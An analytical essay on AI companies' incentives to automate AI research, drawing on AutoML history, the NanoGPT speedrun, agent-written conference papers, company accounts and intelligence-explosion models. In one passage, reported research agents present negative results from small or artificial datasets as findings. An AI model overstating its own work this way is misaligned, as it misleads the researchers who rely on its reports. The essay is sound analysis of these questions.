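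To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. But when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful for a second opinion, but these results don't support letting it choose the direction of research.

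In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. This measures research more directly than a share of code does. But somebody still has to write the prompt, and the tasks Claude leads may be easier or less important than the rest. Even if those tasks had taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, the staff would finish the same work only 1.35 times as fast.

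### Tests outside the companies

Karpathy had sent his agent to the NanoGPT speedrun for ideas. The speedrun is a public contest that produced the Muon optimizer. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed quality on eight GPUs as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, classified every record by how original it was and where the idea came from.

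| Source of the idea | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 times |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6 times |

Multiplying the three figures gives roughly the total. Most of the progress therefore came from finding and adapting existing ideas, which an agent that reads papers should do well. A company could gain a lot from such an agent even if the agent never produced a new idea.

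Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed. METR judged none of the four to be a deep idea, but most recent human records weren't either. Nobody outside those teams knows how many attempts failed, what they cost or how much the human partners contributed. Agents have since done better. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists, among earlier work, a large automated search by the company Prime Intellect that beat its human baseline on the same contest.

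In their own test, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom than a speedrun allows. They took two unpublished papers, both submitted to the leading conference NeurIPS, and gave an agent each paper's research question but not its findings. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for GPUs, and full internet access. It had to produce a paper fit for a top conference. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

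| Criterion | Paper on AI personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both papers were clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented them as findings. Within ten hours both agents had given up their most ambitious aims. They asked other AI systems dozens of times to review their drafts, never got an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats.

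Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so lack of money wasn't the problem. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Developers have also released stronger models since. Even so, the agents failed at deciding what is worth doing and when to start again, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures also suggest is hardest for them. A company would still need experienced researchers to get much value from agents like these.

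### Start-ups and company accounts

Investors have funded companies that want to automate parts of AI development. Ricursive Intelligence, founded by two former Google researchers to automate the design of AI chips, raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion, within months of its launch. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, raised about $135 million in November 2025 at a valuation of about $2.65 billion. Sakana had built the AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored high enough for acceptance.

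These sums are much larger than Google's spending on VeLO, and within months Ricursive had a higher valuation than DataRobot had in 2020. But Sakana also builds AI models for Japanese customers, so its investors weren't paying only for automated research. Ricursive hopes to sell faster chip design to other companies. Investors in either company may expect to profit from sales or a takeover without having a view on what faster research would be worth to a developer such as OpenAI.

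The financial accounts of two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, give a better idea of what companies spend on future models. They listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their finances.

| Company, 2024 | Revenue | Research and development | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 312 million yuan | 2.2 billion yuan | 7 to 1 |
| MiniMax | $30.5 million | $189 million | 6 to 1 |

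Neither company's existing revenue could have justified this spending. Both were betting on later models. Denain and Wu's estimates suggest that final training runs used only a minority of the companies' research computing. The accounts don't show how much either company spent on automating research, and the research and development figures also include the salaries of people who improved existing products.

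### One product with two uses

The AutoML tools that Google sold to retailers were of little use to its own researchers, who already knew how to design an image classifier. With coding agents, however, a bank's programmers and Anthropic's researchers can use the same Claude model through the same software, so an improvement that Anthropic makes for the bank also helps Anthropic's own staff. OpenAI is in the same position with its coding agent, Codex.

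Customers pay a lot for these products. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, only a year after its launch. If C is the cost of developing a coding agent, M is the profit from selling it and R is again the value of faster research, the agent is worth building when

**M + R > C**

As an invented example, suppose an agent costs $1 billion to develop. If the company expects a profit of $2 billion from customers, it should go ahead even if R is zero, so outsiders can learn nothing about R from its decision. If it expects only $600 million from customers and goes ahead anyway, it must value faster research at at least $400 million, unless it has another motive. Outsiders rarely know M or C, and companies may not separate the two uses in their budgets.

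Decisions that help only one of the uses reveal more about a developer's motives. A developer that cared only about customers would have little reason to train its agent to diagnose failed training runs on its own cluster, or to let researchers use thousands of dollars' worth of computing a day while paying customers wait. OpenAI reports that agent use is growing faster among its researchers than in its other teams. But that growth came after the company had built the agent, so it shows what OpenAI will pay to use Codex in research, not why it developed Codex.

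## What the AutoML record can and cannot show about incentives

AI companies had AutoML for about ten years. They relied on it for tuning, used architecture search mostly to adjust networks that already worked, and seem to have made little use of learned optimizers. An observer could conclude that automating AI research was never worth much to them. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. AutoML was a usable means of automating AI research.
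2. Companies knew this and could afford it.
3. How far they took it shows what they expected to gain.
4. What held for AutoML holds for research agents.

If each premise had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, all four would be true only 24% of the time.

### Could AutoML automate research?

Tuning software could automate a small part of research, as Google's heavy use of Vizier shows. But architecture search often did little better than random choice, and VeLO failed on large models. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, recalls that AutoML attracted "immense hype" during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job. One student's memory is weak evidence about companies, though it agrees with the surveys in which many researchers still tuned by hand.

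Lack of effort can't fully explain why the tools were weak, since Google put a lot of computing power into VeLO. Weak interest might still be part of the explanation, because a company that badly wanted automated research would have improved the tools.

A harder test is whether automated search produced any of the advances that mattered most. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared small Transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced in language modelling. They also measured what later improvements added, then extrapolated to the compute that developers were using in 2023. By this estimate, training had become 3,360 times as efficient as with an LSTM. The switch to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352. Another 3.7 came from "Chinchilla scaling", a 2022 rule for dividing compute between a bigger model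 and more training text. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up most of the total:

$$\frac{\log(352\times 3.7)}{\log 3{,}360}\approx 88\%$$

People, not search software, came up with both. Everything else in the estimate adds only a factor of about 2.6. The modern Transformer in these experiments did have one link to automated search, because its activation function, SwiGLU, is built on Swish. But activation functions brought only small gains.

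These figures are uncertain because they extrapolate a long way from experiments whose largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) credits the Transformer with only a sevenfold gain, about 20% of nine years' progress. More of the progress could therefore have come from smaller improvements, including any found by search.

Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest why an automated search might miss a large advance. Chinchilla scaling replaced an earlier rule that researchers had based on smaller models. The two rules gave similar efficiency at those sizes, and Chinchilla scaling was clearly better only in larger models. Software that scored candidates on small proxy tasks would have given the two rules similar scores.

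### Did companies know, and could they pay?

The largest companies could easily afford AutoML research, since even VeLO cost only a tiny fraction of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. It is less clear that companies other than Google understood what AutoML could do, because Google did so much of the early work. The careers of leading AutoML researchers provide some evidence that they did.

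Barret Zoph, who published the first modern architecture search with Quoc Le, left Google for OpenAI in 2022. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026), he worked on ChatGPT and managed the post-training team, which turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. He later co-founded a start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, with Luke Metz, the first author of the VeLO paper, and others. Fortune (2026) reported in January that both men were returning to OpenAI.

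In August Zoph moved again, to Google, which said it wanted his expertise in reinforcement learning and post-training for Gemini. Le left Google the same month. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Le and Jeff Dean were among the founders of a new company, Discovery Loop.

OpenAI therefore employed one of the people who knew architecture search best but gave him a different job. Perhaps he and the company thought post-training was worth more than automated design, or that language models were a better route to automated research. His skills were useful either way, since his original search software was trained with reinforcement learning. A few careers can't show why companies made their choices, but they make it unlikely that OpenAI passed over AutoML out of ignorance.

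### What does a refusal reveal?

Under the break-even rule, a company may turn down a search because faster research is worth little to it or because its managers doubt the tool. Outsiders rarely know which, so they learn very little about R from a refusal.

The third premise has a deeper problem because R is the value of the extra speed from one tool, which may be a tiny part of what full automation would be worth. If software does a share $f$ of the research work instantly, the whole job can speed up by a factor of at most $1/(1-f)$ (Amdahl's law).

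| Share of research work automated | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Automating the first 10% of research work barely speeds it up, but going from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup tenfold. A company could therefore reasonably pay little for AutoML and a great deal for a system that automated the last few human tasks.

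A far-sighted company might still have bought AutoML as a first step toward automating AI research. That makes sense only if AutoML leads to the later steps, and today's research agents developed from language models rather than from bigger architecture searches.

### Do the lessons carry over to agents?

OpenAI's researchers became heavy users of coding agents within about six months of 2026. A forecast of that uptake based on the uptake of architecture search would have been badly wrong. AutoML's weaknesses are more likely to carry over to agents than its slow adoption is.

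Lambert expects agents to do more than AutoML did, including most work on hyperparameters and some on architectures, but he does not expect them to replace top researchers soon. He thinks agents will be good at improving one number, such as a model's test loss, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else.

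Lambert also doubts that a company can speed up research indefinitely by adding agents. He thinks a researcher gains a lot from three or four, but only some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, and hardly anyone could think of 300 good tasks a day. He was writing shortly after Karpathy released autoresearch in March, before most of the growth at OpenAI. Either the heaviest users there have since found enough useful work for many agents, or they are paying for much of the repetition he predicted.

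Others draw the opposite lesson from AutoML. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One professor expected "something like" AutoML to lead to automated research. The professor thought that, with enough compute, AI could search through every decision that affects a model, and saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. A doctoral student they interviewed disagreed, arguing that nobody can tell in advance which ideas will change a field. AutoML had the same limitation, since the software needed a score before it could search.

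### Five explanations for limited uptake

Low expected value is only one possible reason companies made limited use of AutoML. The table compares a prediction from each of five explanations with the record.

| Explanation | Architecture search | Tuning | Learned optimizers | Products | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster research was worth little | Companies search mainly to save on current models. Mostly holds | Companies tune products but not future models. Fails at StepFun | Nobody funds a long shot. Fails: Google built VeLO | Companies sell their tools. Holds | Use stops at what staff savings justify. Doubtful at OpenAI |
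| The tools barely beat hand design | Software only fills in details of human designs. Mostly holds | Tuning spreads because it works better. Holds at Google, partly elsewhere | Developers prefer better formulas designed by people. Holds: Muon | Customers switch to easier tools. Probably holds for text | Use grows as models improve. Holds |
| Compute earned more in larger models | Companies choose cheap searches for large models. Holds | Developers tune small models and reuse the settings. Holds | Projects as big as VeLO are rare. Holds | No clear prediction | Agents get little compute. Fails at OpenAI |
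| Uptake was large but undisclosed | Leading chatbots have searched designs. Unknown | Companies tune more than they disclose. Plausible: MetaP | Flagship models use secret optimizers. Unknown | Companies keep their best tools back. Fails for Vizier | Companies hide how much they use agents. Fails at OpenAI |
| Published gains went to rivals | Companies favour designs fitted to their own chips. Partly holds | Companies keep tuning formulas secret. Mixed: MetaP, but also StepFun | Companies keep good optimizers secret. Fails for VeLO and Lion | No clear prediction | Companies keep their best agents to themselves. Mostly fails so far |

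The explanation that best fits the record is that the tools weren't good enough. This would be circular if the only evidence of their weakness were that companies didn't use them, but architecture search and VeLO also often did poorly in independent tests. Developers quickly adopted Muon, which shows that they weren't indifferent to better optimizers.

The price of human talent supports the same conclusion. 虎嗅网's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that Google paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, with part of the team from his start-up, Character.AI. The deal also included a technology licence, so the money wasn't all for Shazeer. Less than two years later, OpenAI hired him to lead its architecture research. Leading companies clearly cared about better architectures and still relied on people to find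 them.

Spending on larger models probably mattered too. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or nearly 17-fold in two years. Because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs also increased with scale, a company that bought more chips got more out of a design it already had. Managers could easily put off a search that might save 10%. But that 10% was worth more each year as budgets grew, so spending on larger models explains a delay better than a lasting lack of interest.

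It is difficult to rule out that companies put a low value on faster AI research in 2018. No company was earning billions of dollars from language models then, so reaching the next model sooner was worth much less than it is now. Companies could have been right to value faster research so little at the time and still be right to spend heavily on it in 2026.

### How much of the value would a company keep?

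In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI companies have more to gain from automating work across the economy than from automating research. They start from official US productivity figures. Output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and private research and development contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that growth. Including public research raises the contribution to 0.4 points, roughly a fifth of the total. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

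Erdil and Barnett add that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that paid for it. In the break-even rule, this makes *a* small and R less than the research's value to society. They conclude that AI companies will earn more by automating ordinary office work than by building automated scientists.

Erdil and Barnett's figures are averages for the whole economy, and a leading AI developer may be far from average. It can keep a training method secret for a time and use it on models that bring in billions of dollars. Erdil and Barnett also accept that a technology able to automate all research would be highly valuable even if companies used it for nothing else, but they claim it would be worth more in other jobs.

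They also expect research to be hard to automate, because it takes much more than abstract reasoning. They judged that reasoning alone would be enough for only six of 14 typical tasks done by medical scientists, their main example. Unlike medical scientists, who may have to prepare tissue samples, AI researchers do nearly all their work on a computer, where agents have improved most. In 2025 Erdil said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that models were "very far" from doing fairly simple software tasks on their own. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents were finishing many tasks of several hours without help.

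Daniel Paleka takes nearly the opposite view of companies' priorities in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025). He writes that everyone serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research. In his view, companies have no reason yet to automate anything else, except to earn money or attract investors and staff. He expects them to begin with tasks such as finding bugs and monitoring experiments, which take up researchers' time and come with plenty of training data. OpenAI's agents already do well at monitoring training runs.

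Paleka gives no spending figures, and his exception for earning money is broad. Companies would sell agents that do office work under either theory, so sales of coding agents can't show who is right. Erdil and Barnett see selling such agents as the main business, while Paleka sees it as a way to pay for research.

A company might pay for faster research even if it keeps little of the benefit, because it could lose its customers if it falls behind competitors. Transformer argues that the first company to automate AI research stands to gain a decisive advantage. Six of the 25 researchers that Field and colleagues interviewed worried that automated research would concentrate power in this way. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes this as a winner-take-all contest, in which the first to succeed could pull permanently ahead. Managers who believe that may count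 the danger of coming second as part of R, and their fear could determine what they spend even if it is mistaken.

### Would automated research keep accelerating?

A permanent lead is plausible only if automated research keeps getting faster. Erdil and Barnett doubt that it would, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose research output $Y$ depends equally on researchers' effort $L$ and compute $C$:

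$$Y=\left(\tfrac12L^{\rho}+\tfrac12C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Both inputs start at 1, and $\sigma$ measures how easily one can replace the other. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and equipment in American manufacturing. With that value and a fixed supply of chips, ten times as much research effort raises output 2.4-fold, and unlimited effort raises it only about fivefold. A fivefold gain would still be worth a lot to a company, but it isn't a runaway process. This limit disappears if $\sigma$ is 1 or more, and Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of $\sigma$ for AI research.

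Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic about the returns in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software then lets the same chips run more automated researchers, who improve the software again, but improvements also get harder to find. Suppose that each time total research effort doubles, software efficiency doubles $r$ times. In a simple version of the model, the time each doubling of efficiency takes, compared with the one before, is

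$$\frac{t_{k+1}}{t_k}=2^{\,1/r-1}$$

Progress accelerates if $r$ is 2, because each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and slows down if $r$ is one half, because each doubling takes twice as long. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models has been doubling about every six months, probably faster than research effort has grown, which puts $r$ above 1.

They agree that limited compute and long training runs would slow the process, but think more efficient software would also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training. Davidson told Transformer that limited compute was the strongest objection to such an explosion.

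Gundlach and colleagues' work gives another reason for caution. If most measured efficiency gains appear only as companies use more compute, software would improve more slowly on a fixed stock of chips, and the true value of $r$ would be lower than historical data suggest.

The AutoML record can't settle this dispute, because the feedback Eth and Davidson describe begins only when AI can do the whole research cycle. A company could therefore agree with them completely and still have no use for another architecture search.

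### Secrecy and rivals

If faster research becomes valuable enough, a model that speeds up AI research would be worth more inside a company than on the market, and the company might stop selling it. Field calls this an "incentive flip." Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom gave a clear view on what companies would do with such models. Half of those 20 expected companies to keep them internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest expected something in between.

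The interviewees' reasons correspond closely to the explanations for AutoML's limited uptake:

| Reason to keep a research model internal | Interviews | Reason to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a lead over competitors | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited compute | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security, or to stop others copying it | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
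| | | Customers know uses the company doesn't | 4 |
| | | Secrets leak anyway | 3 |

One researcher who had worked at a leading company suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a company short of chips should give them to its own researchers before it serves more customers. But that figure covers only savings on staff and leaves out what the company would pay for speed. A start-up founder replied to the researcher that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and can't do so without showing revenue.

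Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part in the interviews, and ten of those came through personal contacts or recommendations. People who worry about automated research may have been more willing to talk about it. The interviews also cover what researchers expected in 2025, not what companies have done.

So far, companies have mostly sold their agents, just as Google sold Vizier and architecture search. Transformer's interviewees thought in 2025 that the best internal models were only about one release ahead of public ones, partly because companies need to impress investors. Secrecy therefore explains gaps in what we know about leading models better than it explains AutoML's limited uptake in general.

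More recently, the companies have described automated research as close and potentially dangerous. According to Field, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Endorsing a statement requires little of a company, so it is weaker evidence of incentives than spending is. But a company that expected only small savings from research agents would have no obvious reason to support such a request.

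### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Much of the missing evidence is in companies' accounts and computer logs. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research, and three bear directly on incentives: how a company divides its compute among activities, what share of its research spending goes to compute, and how many researchers it employs. Toner and colleagues would also track which tasks companies give to AI, and how far their internal models are ahead of their released ones.

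The share of research spending that goes to compute is easy to calculate but easy to misread, because it can rise without any automation. Suppose a company spends $500 million on research staff and $500 million on compute, a share of 50%. If it then trains a much larger model and its compute bill rises to $2 billion, the share becomes 80%. To distinguish automation from larger models, an observer also needs to know how the company uses its compute, including how much goes to running agents for its own researchers.

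Toner and colleagues suggest a more revealing measure, the ratio of compute used for experiments designed mainly by AI to compute used for experiments designed mainly by people. It would show how far managers trust an agent's judgement with expensive equipment. If the ratio stayed low while agents did well in tests of experimental design, weak tools would no longer convincingly explain it.

Headcount would help show whether a company is automating research mainly to save on staff or to work faster. A company that mainly wants to cut its wage bill should employ fewer researchers as it uses more agents, while one that mainly wants speed would keep its researchers and have them run more experiments. Toner and colleagues add that a company might dismiss junior engineers while hiring senior scientists, which would suggest that it expects to automate coding before it automates the choice of research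 questions. They also warn that if agents take over work quickly, hiring may take time to reflect the change.

A growing gap between internal and public models would support the idea that companies fear helping their rivals. But safety tests and government restrictions can also delay a release, so companies would have to explain each delay before the gap could be attributed to that fear.

Companies could answer some of the simpler remaining questions about AutoML. Google could say what share of Vizier's jobs served research on future models, and leading developers could name the optimizers they used for their older flagship models. These disclosures would show whether AutoML was used much more than outsiders know, and after several years they should reveal little to competitors.

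Companies may refuse to publish the more sensitive figures. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments confidentially collect data on compute and spending, and perhaps publish only industry totals. Outside researchers can already estimate headcounts and some uses of compute from public sources.

Toner and colleagues caution that even good data may not settle how far automation will go. People who expect rapid progress can treat any bottleneck as temporary, and sceptics can reply that companies have automated only the easy tasks. Spending data would be more useful for the narrower question of incentives, especially when chips are scarce and a company has to choose between using them for its own agents and for paying customers.
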